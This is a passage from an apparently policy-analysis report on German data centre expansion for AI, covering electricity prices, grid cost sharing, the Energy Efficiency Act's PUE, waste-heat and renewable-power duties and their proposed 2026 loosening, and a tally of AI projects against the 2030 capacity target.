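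These associations have an obvious interest in subsidies, but their argument has some merit, because a cost difference of 9 percent can be decisive for a company that rents out computing power in a competitive market. If a chip drawing 1.5 kW rents for 2.20 euros an hour, the example site would earn less than 20 million euros a year after the costs in the table, while the same site in Finland would earn about 110 million. The German operator could hardly survive a further fall in rents.

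When chips are scarce and rents are high, speed matters more. At a rent of 3 euros an hour, the German site would earn about 390 million euros a year. An operator that waited another year for a grid connection would lose that sum, as much as it would save on electricity in four years in Finland or six in France. At 2.50 euros an hour, a year's delay would cost less than two years of Finnish savings. The price of electricity therefore matters more as AI computing becomes an ordinary commodity.

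A site in northern Europe may offer both cheaper power and an earlier connection than one in Germany, but the arguments about price and grid access suggest different policies. A subsidy of 1 cent per kWh costs 8.4 million euros a year for each site of this size and adds no grid capacity. As long as new sites wait seven years or more for a grid connection, cheaper electricity will mainly raise the profits of data centres that already have one. eco itself says that there will be no expansion without fast grid connections.

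Past investment decisions give mixed evidence on whether electricity prices drive data centres abroad. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity consumption rose from 5 percent to 23 percent in ten years, although large users there paid the third-highest price in BDEW's comparison. In 2025, operators around Frankfurt were expected to add more capacity than those in Paris, where electricity cost about half as much. In November 2025, Google announced 5.5 billion euros of investment in Germany, including a new data centre in Dietzenbach near Frankfurt. It had earlier given up its site in Mittenwalde, but blamed the grid connection, not the price of electricity.

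AI projects that can choose their location more freely have gone to places with cheap electricity. When OpenAI announced a 230 MW site near Narvik in northern Norway in July 2025, it cited the region's plentiful hydropower and cool climate. The German government sees a wider shift towards Scandinavia, the United Arab Emirates and parts of the United States. It attributes this shift to low energy prices, renewable power and short permit procedures, so these moves alone do not prove that price was decisive.

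Training is the AI work most likely to move abroad for cheaper electricity, because cloud services that depend on data stored in Frankfurt are much harder to move. Data protection rules do more to discourage companies from moving computing to the United States than to the Nordic countries, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them process personal data anywhere in the European Economic Area, including Finland and Norway. A German hospital or bank may still prefer a German site, and some public contracts require one.

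High electricity prices alone are unlikely to prevent Germany from meeting its AI target. The Borderstep Institute forecast an almost fourfold increase under existing German conditions, including current electricity prices. Price is a greater obstacle to attracting additional AI sites, which Germany could use to close the gap to its overall target.

### Who pays for the larger grid?

Other electricity users are likely to pay part of the cost of expanding the grid for data centres. In October 2026 the rating agency Moody's warned that data centre operators in Europe often pay for their own connection but not for all of the expansion it requires further up the grid. Neiss's *Moody’s* (2026), an article in a German trade magazine, reports that these costs could be passed on to households and other companies through network charges. Grid operators also often have to invest long before they can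 recover the money.

Moody's expects data centres to use 30 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2035 and 17 percent of the Netherlands'. In many large European markets, the share was about 2.5 percent in 2025. Germany, at around 4 percent, is much closer to those markets than to Ireland, so the national effect on bills should be smaller. But local grids may have to grow much more than the national average in areas with several large sites.

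A data centre can raise or lower other customers' network charges, depending on how much new grid it needs and how much it pays. At the full network charge of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example site contributes 17 million euros a year. If it uses spare capacity, most of this money lowers the charges for everyone else. If grid operators have to build substations and lines for 200 million euros to supply it, interest, depreciation and upkeep come to perhaps 15 million a year, and the site roughly covers its costs. With the 80 percent discount for steady users, it pays only about 3 million, and other customers make up the difference.

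Much of that difference reaches them through the surcharge for special grid use, which funds the discounts for large users and the extra grid costs in regions with a lot of renewable power. A household using 3,500 kWh a year pays about 55 euros for it, before value added tax. The example site pays about 435,000 euros, but would pay 13 million euros if the household rate applied to all its electricity.

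The discounts for the additional 2,980 MW in the government's target could total about 400 million euros a year if all the new sites used power as steadily as the example site. That would cost a household less than 3 euros a year if it were spread evenly over all German electricity. A household's actual share would be higher, because large users pay so little of the surcharge. The effect is small, but it would be hard to defend if the data centres also received subsidised electricity.

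Large users already pay much less for the grid than small ones. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, found that companies using 70 to 150 GWh paid 15.5 cents per kWh, 11.7 cents less than small users. Half of the gap came from lower network charges. Part of that discount is fair, since a data centre on the high-voltage grid does not use the low-voltage cables that supply homes. According to a study for BDEW, total grid costs will rise from just over 30 billion euros in 2023 to more than 70 billion in 2045, and under the present rules network charges will double for low-voltage customers and rise by 30 percent for industry on the medium-voltage grid. AgNES will therefore determine how a much larger bill is divided, and data centres are only one cause of the increase.

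Additional demand can also raise the wholesale price of power. When data centres need more electricity on a windless evening, gas plants with higher costs have to run, and the most expensive plant needed sets the wholesale price for everyone. An increase of 0.1 cents per kWh would cost German users about 530 million euros a year, more than the network discounts in the example. Enough new wind farms, solar parks and batteries could prevent this increase if they started operating at about the same time as the data centres.

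Moody's considers further government intervention possible, including additional levies and stricter conditions for new connections. Ireland already requires data centres with new connections of 10 MVA or more to provide matching generation or storage on site or nearby, and to cover at least 80 percent of their yearly demand with additional renewable projects in Ireland. Such conditions protect other users better than a levy because they add supply as well as money. They also make a site more expensive and slower to build, which is a smaller problem for Ireland than for Germany because Ireland already has more data centres than its grid can comfortably supply. Germany would do better to end the discount for steady loads and charge new data centres the full cost of the grid they use, with a lower charge for those that reduce their load when the grid is full.

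## What do the energy-efficiency rules demand, and can new AI data centres meet them?

The Energy Efficiency Act (EnEfG) limits the energy overhead of German data centres, measured as power usage effectiveness (PUE). It also requires new sites to pass on some of their waste heat and operators to buy renewable electricity. The act has been in force since November 2023, but as of December 2026 no data centre was yet required to meet a PUE limit. The government wants to loosen several of these duties before they take effect.

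### What the 2023 act requires

The act covers data centres with an electrical load of at least 300 kW, which includes practically every commercial site but few office server rooms. The duties depend on when a site opens, so Bitkom's guide for operators, *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), has separate chapters for sites that start before and after July 2026. Older sites must reach an annual average PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. Sites that open on or after 1 July 2026 must reach 1.2 within two years, which means their cooling and other overhead may use at most a fifth as much electricity as their computers.

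The stricter limit for new sites appears to come from parliament. In 2023 the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, described a bill that required all data centres to reach a PUE of 1.3 by 2030. The German average was 1.57 in 2021, but new large sites already routinely achieved 1.3 or better. The governing parties then changed the data centre rules in committee, and the Bundestag's committee report lists a better PUE among the changes.

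New sites must also reach a minimum energy reuse factor (ERF), the share of their energy that is reused, mostly as heat. The minimum is 10 percent for sites opening from July 2026, 15 percent from July 2027 and 20 percent from July 2028. The act exempts an operator if reuse falls short because of later events that are not its fault, if a municipality or heat network operator signs an agreement to build a suitable network within ten years, or if the operator of a nearby network does not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months.

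Since January 2024, operators have had to match half of their electricity use with renewable power, and the share rises to 100 percent in January 2027. They must also run an energy or environmental management system, publish and report data on each site every year, and tell customers how much electricity their equipment has used.

For most operators, the electricity bill is a stronger incentive to be efficient than the maximum fine of 100,000 euros. If the AI site in the electricity price example, with 100 MW of computing equipment, ran at a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2, it would use another 70 GWh and pay over 10 million euros more for electricity each year. German law lets an authority exceed the maximum fine to take away the profit from an offence, but an operator profits from wasting power only if it saved money on the cooling equipment.

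### What would the amendment change?

The cabinet adopted an amendment on 24 June 2026. The table compares the act with the bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026).

| Duty | Act of 2023 | Cabinet bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 300 kW | 500 kW of installed IT |
| PUE, sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
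| PUE, sites opened from July 2026 | 1.2 within two years | 1.2 within four years |
| ERF, sites opened from July 2026 | 10%, later 15% and 20% | Same percentages, more exemptions |
| Renewable electricity | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2027 | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2030 |
| Consumption data for customers | Required | Dropped |
| Published site data | Required | Required, except for business secrets and confidential data |
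| Maximum fine | 100,000 euros | 100,000 euros |

The bill would also rename the main section, from "climate-neutral" to "energy-efficient" data centres. It adds one duty that affects every large AI site. Before deciding to invest more than 100 million euros, a company would have to assess different ways of saving energy, including flexible demand, but it would not have to choose the most efficient one.

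The government treats the bill as urgent because Germany missed the October 2025 deadline for the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and the European Commission has opened infringement proceedings. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor* (2026) announced the bill's arrival in parliament on 17 September. The first reading took place on the night of 24–25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). Environmental groups and the industry disagreed sharply before October's committee hearing, according to Oder's *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (2026). The changes were still only planned on 23 October, and there was no sign of a final vote by early December.

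The old rules therefore still apply, including to sites that have opened since July. If the amendment does not take effect by the end of the year, operators will have to cover all their consumption with renewable power from 1 January 2027. They would risk little by missing that date, because the bill's list of offences covers the PUE and heat duties but not the renewable-power duty, and parliament could still postpone it a few weeks later.

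### Does the PUE limit become stricter?

In its March strategy, the government promised more practical PUE rules. On 31 July, it told parliament that an "even stricter" PUE requirement would make the efficiency rules more ambitious. The bill contains no such requirement. It raises the PUE limits for older sites, keeps the limit for new sites at 1.2 and gives new sites two more years to meet it.

The government was probably comparing the bill with its own earlier draft. In April the economics ministry had proposed weaker PUE limits and wanted to judge new buildings by their design PUE, which engineers calculate before a site opens, instead of the PUE measured in operation. Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* notes that the cabinet version no longer contains this relief. Bitkom complained on the day of the decision that negotiations between the ministries had made the efficiency rules worse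 and no longer workable. The limit for new sites is therefore stricter than in the April draft but no stricter than in the 2023 law. The government may also have meant that 1.2 is lower than the limits for older sites, but that has been true since 2023.

Either way, the government's answer was misleading. Die Linke had asked about the climate effects of doubling capacity, so a reader would take the answer to mean that new sites will have to be more efficient than the present law requires.

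Critics say large technology companies influenced the loosening of the rules. LobbyControl, a German group that tracks lobbying, compared the ministry's changes with the companies' demands point by point. Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, accused the government of giving in to the companies' interests instead of limiting consumption and using waste heat. The changes do overlap with the demands, but that doesn't make the demands wrong, and the cabinet dropped one of the changes operators wanted most, the design PUE.

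### Who could still see the figures?

The bill would make much less information about individual sites public. Operators could withhold anything that counts as a business secret or as confidential. The authorities would also have to keep the reported data confidential, and could share it without consent only with researchers or in aggregated, anonymous form. Die Linke asked how the public could then judge the environmental effects. The government replied that the EU directive allows the exception for business secrets and that tenants would have to help colocation operators with their reports.

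The exception has a basis in EU law, but there seems little reason to keep a site's yearly PUE or its share of reused heat secret. A municipality planning a heat network needs to know what heat a nearby data centre can supply. A separate public platform for waste heat would still list the yearly quantity, the temperature and when the heat is available, though the bill lets the authorities withhold security-sensitive entries.

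Customers would also lose information about how much power their equipment uses. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, wanted to keep the duty to provide it. This is sensible because PUE leaves out the efficiency of the computers, and a customer who sees that old servers are running almost idle can switch them off.

The reports could also help the government check progress towards its 2030 target. Under the bill, every data centre of 500 kW or more would report its IT connection load, type and opening date. The reports would not cover small server rooms, and a site's type may not show how much of its load serves AI. But officials would have yearly figures for most of the growth well before the first planned check in early 2029.

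### Can a half-empty site meet the PUE limit?

The fixed part of a data centre's energy overhead comes from transformers and backup power systems, which constantly lose some electricity, and from pumps, lighting and air conditioning that keep running when the servers have little work. The energy used for the rest of the cooling rises and falls with the servers' load.

A data centre built for 20 MW of computing equipment might have an overhead, including cooling, of a fixed 2 MW plus 8 percent of the computing load. At full load the overhead is 3.6 MW and the PUE is 1.18. At 40 percent load, the computers draw 8 MW and the overhead falls to 2.64 MW, but the PUE rises to 1.33, which exceeds the limit.

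The table also includes a liquid-cooled AI site of the same size, with an assumed overhead of a fixed 1 MW plus 5 percent of the load.

| Average computing load | Air-cooled site | Liquid-cooled AI site |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.205 | 1.11 |
| 57% (German average in 2025) | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.30 |

The air-cooled site needs an average load of 83 percent to reach a PUE of 1.2, which few colocation sites achieve. Suppose its tenants add a fifth of the design load each year, so the load averages 40 percent in the second year and 80 percent in the fourth. The site would clearly miss the two-year deadline in the present act and narrowly miss the four-year deadline in the bill. After that, meeting the limit would depend on tenants who book more power than they use. Gleiss Lutz points out that colocation operators can usually influence how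 much power tenants use only through their contracts. They could charge for unused capacity, but a bank that keeps spare servers for emergencies will still not run them at full load.

Better engineering solves part of the problem. If the operator divides the cooling and backup power into four units and runs only two of them at 40 percent load, the fixed overhead falls to about 1 MW and the PUE to 1.205. This is harder for sites that must keep two complete systems running in case one fails. The higher limits are reasonable for older buildings of this kind, because the operator cannot easily replace the cooling while customers are using the halls.

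Using design PUE would solve the problem of empty halls, but nobody would then check whether the site runs as planned. AlgorithmWatch was right to oppose the change for new buildings, because badly set controls can waste a lot of power even in a well-designed building. Bitkom (2026), commenting on the April draft, welcomed the plan to take account of how heavily customers use new sites. A measured limit that varies with load could satisfy both sides, for example a PUE of 1.2 at 80 percent load and 1.3 at 40 percent. No version of the amendment seems to have included such a limit.

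AI sites can meet the requirement more easily because their chips are usually busy and liquid cooling needs less power than blowing cold air through a hall. Liquid can also carry heat away at a higher temperature, so for most of the year the operator can release the heat outdoors without running refrigeration machines. In the example, only an AI site that stays nearly empty for years would miss 1.2.

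Measured values from large sites support this. The Öko-Institut cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centre in St. Ghislain, Belgium, and Google reported the same average for all its own large data centres in 2024. The American energy laboratory NREL has reported about 1.04 for its liquid-cooled supercomputers. These are good sites whose owners control the computers, so they show what is technically possible rather than what a German colocation operator can expect. Commercial AI sites that opened in Germany in 2026 cannot have a full year's average yet.

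The limit will also have little direct effect before 2030, because most of the capacity for the target will open late in the decade and sites have time to comply after opening. Under the bill, a site that opens in 2028 has until 2032, and even under the present act, a site that opens after the end of 2028 has until after 2030. Operators still have to plan for the limit now, because changing a cooling system after construction is expensive.

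### Who can use the heat?

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. The AI site in the electricity price example uses 840 GWh a year, so an ERF of 20 percent means finding customers for 168 GWh of heat. In Frankfurt's Gallus district, the utility Mainova designed the heating for the Westville development of about 1,300 flats to draw at least 60 percent of its heat from a neighbouring Telehouse data centre. Heat pumps raise the temperature from about 30 to 70 degrees Celsius, and Mainova expects to save around 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If a new flat needs 5 MWh of heat a year, the AI site would have to supply 60 percent of the heat for more than 40 developments of that size.

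The main technical obstacle to supplying waste heat to heat networks is its temperature. Air-cooled halls give off heat at about 30 degrees and liquid-cooled computers at 40 to 60 degrees, while many older heat networks need 90 degrees or more in winter. A large heat pump that raises heat from 30 to 90 degrees delivers about 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity, and about 4.5 kWh if it starts from 50 degrees. If electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, running the pump costs 5 cents per kWh of heat when starting from 30 degrees and 3.3 cents when starting from 50.

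The heat pumps and the pipe add to this. If the heat pumps cost 800 euros per kilowatt, the pipe costs 3 million euros per kilometre and the network is 5 kilometres away, the total investment is 50 to 55 million euros. Spread over 20 years at 8 percent interest, that adds a little over 2 cents per kilowatt-hour of heat. Heat then costs about 7 cents from the air-cooled site and under 6 from the liquid-cooled site. Heat from an existing gas boiler costs roughly 6 cents, assuming a gas price of 4 cents and a carbon price of 75 euros per tonne. AI sites can therefore supply heat at a competitive price, but only close to a network, because at 20 kilometres the pipe would add another 2 cents.

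Homes need little heat in summer, but the data centre produces as much then as in January. Because the duty applies to the yearly total, the site can make up for the summer by delivering more heat in colder months. If a network takes heat for only 5,000 hours between autumn and spring, the AI site has to deliver about 34 MW during those hours, a little over a third of the heat it produces. A large city's network can absorb that much, but a small town's usually cannot.

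The act does not specify who pays. Under both the present rules and the bill, the data centre operator must offer the heat at cost, and Bitkom says operators are willing to supply it without making a profit. The heat network operator normally pays for the pumps and pipes, and federal grants can cover up to 40 percent of such investments. A utility that borrows for 20 years takes a considerable risk, because AI chips lose their value in about five years and the tenant may leave. The utility also needs a second heat source in case the supply is interrupted.

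Under the bill, electricity used only to raise the temperature of waste heat does not count towards PUE. Without that rule, an operator that ran its own heat pumps could fail the PUE limit because it had met the heat duty.

### What happens where there is no heat network?

The current act is oddly harder on remote sites than on those near a heat network. A data centre near a network is exempt if the network's operator does not accept its offer. A data centre with no network nearby needs an agreement with a municipality that intends to build one, even if there are too few homes to justify the pipes. The sites with spare grid capacity that suit AI training are often far from a city, so a developer may have to choose between a site with enough power and one with customers for its heat.

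The bill would solve this problem by exempting operators if a cost-benefit analysis proved that no technically and economically reasonable connection to an existing or planned network was available. Gleiss Lutz expects this to be one of the most common exemptions in practice and says that the government intends it particularly for large AI data centres. The operator would still have to leave enough space for heat equipment to allow a later connection, which costs little in a building of this size.

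Another change goes too far. It would let a site deliver less than the required percentage of its heat as soon as it was connected to a heat network. Some leeway is fair because some networks are too small to take 20 percent of a large site's heat, but the bill sets no minimum. Read literally, it would let an operator comply by building a connection and delivering 1 percent. Requiring operators to deliver as much heat as the network can take would avoid this. Operators could also count heat used in their own offices, though a data centre has few offices.

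Even an exempt developer may want a heat contract, because under rules like Netze BW's it earns 34 of 100 points in the competition for a grid connection. A connection is worth far more to a data centre than avoiding a fine. If a site opens three years earlier because it supplies heat, the operator can easily afford the pipe. In crowded grid areas, the connection rules may therefore do more than the Energy Efficiency Act to increase the use of waste heat.

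### What does 100 percent renewable power mean?

Operators have to match their consumption with renewable electricity on an accounting basis. A data centre draws power from the same grid as everyone else, but over the year its operator buys as many megawatt-hours of renewable power as the site uses. The operator proves this with guarantees of origin, which are certificates that wind, solar and hydropower plants receive for each megawatt-hour they generate. Because the certificates can be sold separately from the electricity, an operator can use one from a Norwegian hydropower plant to cover power used on a windless January night.

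This makes the duty cheap. Certificates have cost from less than 1 euro to several euros per megawatt-hour in recent years. The AI site would pay 0.8 million euros a year for them at 1 euro and 4.2 million at 5 euros, compared with an annual electricity bill of about 127 million. Postponing the full duty from 2027 to 2030 would save it half the certificate cost each year, so the delay is unlikely to affect where companies build data centres.

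Cheap certificates also do little for the climate, because an old hydropower plant generates the same amount of electricity whether or not a German data centre buys its certificates. German plants that receive state support for renewable power receive no certificates, so domestic certificates are scarcer than one would expect from the amount of wind and solar power.

A long-term contract with a new wind or solar farm, often for ten years or more, is more useful because the farm's owner can borrow against the income. Prices are confidential and vary widely, but in recent years they have been roughly 4 to 6 cents per kWh for German solar power and 6 to 8 cents for onshore wind, before network charges and levies. These prices are below a wholesale price of 8.9 cents, but the buyer gets the power when the sun shines or the wind blows. A data centre needs a steady supply, so it has to sell the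 surplus when prices are low and buy the rest when they are high.

To cover 840 GWh over the year, the example site needs about 280 MW of onshore wind turbines, or three times as much solar capacity. A large cloud company with a good credit rating can sign several such contracts. A colocation operator, whose tenants may leave after five years, will find this harder. If data centres use 44 TWh in 2030, covering all of it would take the equivalent of about 15 GW of onshore wind turbines. Existing farms whose 20 years of state support have ended can provide some of that, but most operators will probably keep buying certificates for much of their power.

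Requiring operators to match their consumption with renewable power hour by hour would have a much greater effect and cost far more. The bill instead keeps a rule that operators can meet with little effort, so the industry's complaints about this rule deserve less weight than its complaints about PUE.

### What is the EU planning?

Most of the German duties go beyond European law. According to Bitkom, only the reports and the cost-benefit analysis for waste heat derive from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. A 2024 Commission regulation already requires operators of data centres of 500 kW or more to send figures on energy, water and heat to a European database. The bill would add the same list of figures and the same threshold to the German act, so operators would not have to file two slightly different reports.

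The European Commission wants to use the database for a common rating scheme that would let customers compare data centres in different countries. It has also announced a package on data centre efficiency that may include minimum standards. In July 2026 the German government still described the EU's work on energy and data centres as ongoing. If the scheme relies on yearly PUE without correcting for load, a new, half-empty colocation building will get a worse rating than an old, full one, and tenants may avoid it while it still has space to fill.

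In September, Bitkom (2026) called for workable requirements and uniform rules across Europe. A common minimum standard would help Germany in one respect, because developers could not avoid it by moving from Hesse to France or Finland. It might also be weaker than the German limit of 1.2, and the government would then have to decide whether to keep that limit. Developers who order cooling equipment in 2027 for a site that opens in 2029 need to know the standard when they order. A second rule change shortly after the German amendment would probably trouble them more than the limit itself.

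### Do the rules keep investors away?

The efficiency rules cost an AI site very little, so the PUE limit is a poor reason for an investor to avoid Germany. A liquid-cooled site meets that limit without special effort, and a remote one would be exempt from the heat duty under the bill. Certificates cost at most about 4 million euros a year, which is less than half a percent of the site's total yearly costs of around 1 billion euros. By comparison, a company could save 7 to 9 percent by moving to France or Finland.

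Operators of AI sites also have a strong financial reason to keep overhead low, and the scarcer grid connections are, the less they need a law to make them efficient. With a 100 MW grid connection, a site can supply 83 MW of computing equipment if its peak overhead is 20 percent, but only 77 MW if it is 30 percent. At 80 percent utilisation and the rent of 2 euros per kWh from the earlier examples, the lost 6 MW would have earned about 90 million euros a year.

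Colocation operators have a better case. Their tenants' behaviour could make them miss the limit, and although the fine is small, lenders and large customers do not like a building that is in breach of the law every year. This matters for the overall target because most of the gap between it and the Borderstep forecast is in ordinary computing. AlgorithmWatch counters, citing a public survey, that most German and European operators have few problems with the existing rules. The survey is some evidence against the industry's warnings, but the operators answered it before the limits took effect. Investment has continued under the act. German capacity grew faster in 2025 than in the years before the act, and Google announced its new site near Frankfurt two years after the act came into force.

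The rules save a limited amount of electricity. If all older data centres had to reach a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.4, they would use at most 1.1 TWh less a year, about 5 percent of what German data centres used in 2025. This figure assumes that every older site would otherwise only just meet the 1.4 limit, but many already do better. For a typical older site with 20 MW of computing equipment, going from 1.43 to 1.3 saves about 13 GWh and 2 million euros a year, enough to pay back a 10 million euro investment in cooling in five years. The government's relief for older sites therefore partly protects operators from an investment that would pay for itself, although some buildings would cost much more to convert. Among new sites, the rule mainly affects those that are badly planned.

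*Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Gröger, 2026), written for the Öko-Institut, defends the 2023 act as an important basis for saving energy and importing less of it. The opposition called the cabinet's decision a step backwards, while the government promised relief, according to *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (Tageblatt, 2026). The government estimates that companies will save 760 million euros a year, but the relief for data centres is hard to quantify because this figure covers the whole bill, including the higher threshold for energy management systems in other industries.

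Efficient sites may plausibly win more local support, but there is little evidence for this. Cheap heat gives a town a reason to accept a large windowless building that would otherwise bring it only noise and a busy substation. However, the dispute in Neckarwestheim was partly about whether the data centre would replace lost tax revenue, so municipalities will probably want tax revenue as well as heat.

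The Greens have proposed a more effective use of efficiency standards, which is to give particularly efficient and sustainable data centres priority for grid connections. The Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) summarises their September 2026 motion. The proposal suits the target because a site with less overhead gets more computing out of each megawatt of scarce grid capacity. Grid operators would have to rank projects by promised efficiency, since no measurements exist before a site opens, and the government would need a penalty well above 100,000 euros for developers who break their promise. The obvious penalty would be a smaller grid connection, which would free the wasted capacity for other customers.

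## Which projects could deliver the capacity by 2030, and do they have power?

Nobody, including the government, publishes a full list of German data centre projects. In August 2026 Germany launched a national register of data centres with figures on energy and water use. Stenlund (2026), in *Tyskland planerar att bygga dubbelt så många datacenter*, reports that it covers only about 300 of the country's roughly 2,000 sites. Any total must therefore come from company announcements, which usually give the investment in euros, sometimes the capacity in megawatts and rarely the state of the grid connection.

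### The largest projects

The table lists the best-known AI projects and the main expansions by American cloud companies, as of early December 2026. Where a company has announced only the number of AI chips, the capacity is calculated at 1.5 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the server.

| Operator and place | Capacity | Investment in euros | Stage | Opening | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
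| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau | 200 MW, IT or grid unclear | 11 billion | Under construction | First part at the end of 2027 | Very probably secured for the first part |
| Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | About 15 MW IT | 1 billion | Running | Early 2026 | In place |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Jülich | About 16 MW IT | 0.5 billion | Running | 2025 | In place |
| Google, Dietzenbach | No firm figure | Part of 5.5 billion | Under construction | Probably by 2029 | Presumably secured |
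| Microsoft, Rhineland | No firm figure | 3.2 billion, including Frankfurt | Under construction | In stages | Presumably secured for current buildings only |
| Amazon, Brandenburg | No firm figure | 7.8 billion by 2040 | First part running | 2026 | In place for the first part |
| Advisum, Isar | 100 MW, IT or grid unclear | At least 1 billion, including a battery | Announced | 2029 or 2030 | Not secured |
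| Orrön Energy, several sites | 2,100 MW grid | Open | Connections offered | From 2030 | Offered in December 2026 |
| German AI gigafactory | About 150 MW IT | 3 to 5 billion | EU tender in preparation in July 2026 | 2029 at the earliest | No site chosen |

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, has the largest German AI project under construction. Its site in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, is on the land of a former coal power station and is due to start operating at the end of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026). When Schwarz announced the project in November 2025, it said the site would have an initial connected load of 200 MW and room for up to 100,000 AI chips. If the 200 MW is the grid connection capacity, the site can power about 160 MW of computing equipment, which is close to the 150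 MW that 100,000 chips would need. Part of the site will serve Schwarz's ordinary cloud business, so the AI capacity may be smaller.

In parliament in April 2026, Minister Wildberger gave four examples of Germany's momentum: an 11 billion euro investment in Brandenburg, JUPITER, the industrial AI site in Munich and the large new data centres in the Rhineland. He did not give the capacity of any of them in megawatts. The Munich site has about 10,000 Nvidia chips, but it provides only about 1 percent of the extra AI capacity that the target requires. JUPITER opened in 2025 and is probably part of the baseline, in which case it contributes nothing to the increase.

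American companies are behind many of the new projects (Euronews, *Deutschlands Rechenzentren*, 2026). Rinke and Burger (2026), in *Germany Seeks Doubling of AI Data Centers by 2030*, list Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the biggest spenders on German data infrastructure, and report that non-German providers ran much of the 530 MW of AI capacity Germany had at the end of 2025. The government says it welcomes investment from outside the EU, though its strategy is aimed mainly at German and European companies. In the table, the Schwarz site is the only large non-American project under construction.

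The investment figures are hard to compare. Amazon's 7.8 billion euros cover spending until 2040, including running costs, while Google's 5.5 billion cover 2026 to 2029 and also pay for offices and an existing site in Hanau. Microsoft announced its 3.2 billion in February 2024, so it has already spent some of the money on capacity in the 2025 baseline.

Operators also plan several colocation campuses, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. Data4 plans 180 MW in Hanau, Virtus 300 MW in Wustermark near Berlin, and NTT about 480 MW in Nierstein. Together they would provide about 960 MW, almost a third of the increase needed for the overall target, but operators build such campuses one hall at a time and some halls will open after 2030. Vantage Data Centers (2025), which builds for the large cloud companies, put its current investment in Germany at several billion euros but did not give the capacity.

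### Which of them have power?

Companies rarely publish their connection contracts, but a data centre's opening date gives some evidence of whether it has power. The earliest new connections in the transmission system operators' (TSOs') first round start in 2029 in eastern Germany and in 2032 in Amprion's area. A data centre that opens in Lübbenau in 2027 must therefore rely on an earlier connection promise or a connection from the local grid. The same is true of Google's site in Dietzenbach, south of Frankfurt. Neither company is likely to spend billions on a building without a date for its power.

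The evidence that projects will have power is weaker for later stages. Schwarz may need a new promise of power to expand beyond the first 200 MW, and Microsoft has said that power for its further plans in the Rhineland could take until after 2040. A company can therefore have a secure connection for the buildings under construction but none for the rest of its announced campus.

Orrön Energy, by contrast, has offers for more grid capacity than any other named project, but has yet to find the partners, tenants and money to use it. The TSOs do not publish who holds the 4.5 GW they promised data centres before April 2026, so some of the projects with the best chance of opening by 2030 may not appear on any public list.

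### How much AI capacity do the projects add up to?

The fourfold target requires 1,500 to 1,600 MW more AI and HPC capacity than in 2025. Where a company has published only its investment, dividing that sum by the cost per megawatt of an AI site gives a rough upper limit for the capacity. At 30 million euros per megawatt for hardware and 13 million for the building, Google's 5.5 billion euros would pay for at most 130 MW of AI capacity and Microsoft's 3.2 billion for 75 MW. Google's limit could be higher because it designs its own AI chips and may pay less for them, but both companies will spend much of the money on ordinary cloud servers.

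The table totals the capacity that could be running by the end of 2030. The low column includes only capacity that is already in use, or under construction with a published size.

| Group | Projects | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation since 2025 | Munich and unnamed sites | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| Under construction | Lübbenau, in the high case also Google and Microsoft | 150 MW | 350 MW |
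| Connection offered, not under construction | Orrön Energy | 0 MW | 170 MW |
| Only announced | Isar and a gigafactory | 0 MW | 250 MW |
| Total | | 290 MW | 910 MW |

The 140 MW is the growth in AI and HPC use from 2025 to 2026. The high case assumes that a tenth of Orrön Energy's 2.1 GW is in use by the end of 2030, all of it for AI. It also assumes that the Isar project opens on time and that Germany wins a gigafactory.

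Projects under construction would supply 9 to 23 percent of the required increase, and those with an offered connection at most 11 percent. Projects that are only announced would add at most another 17 percent. Even if everything in the table goes well, the named projects would supply only about 60 percent of the increase, and in the low case less than a fifth.

The total could be too high because some capacity may be counted twice. A company may bid for the gigafactory with a site already on the list. Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz and the hosting company Ionos each registered interest in 2025, and if Schwarz won with Lübbenau, up to 150 MW would appear twice. Orrön Energy might also lease a site to Google or Microsoft, which could count the investment as part of its own programme.

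But the omissions are probably much larger. Borderstep expects colocation sites to provide nearly all of Germany's growth, and operators that build halls for cloud companies seldom announce whether the customer will install AI chips. AI capacity can also grow without a new building or grid connection. Colocation data centres had about 1,500 MW of IT connection load in 2025. If customers switched a tenth of that load to AI systems, AI capacity would rise by 150 MW, as much as Lübbenau would add, while the national total would stay the same. Some halls would need liquid cooling first.

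Bitkom's 2025 count of almost 5,500 MW of announced projects includes a 1,000 MW project in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which is not in the table because its completion is so uncertain. If it opened in full by 2030 and served only AI, the high case would exceed the target. However, Germany has no site of that size, and completing one in four years would be very fast.

To meet its AI target, Germany therefore needs at least 600 MW, and possibly over 1,200 MW, from sites that nobody has publicly identified as AI projects. This gap does not prove that Germany will miss the target. To meet the overall target, developers would have to complete 54 percent of the listed 5,500 MW by the end of 2030, which is a high share for a list that includes early-stage plans.

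### Why did some projects fail or stall?

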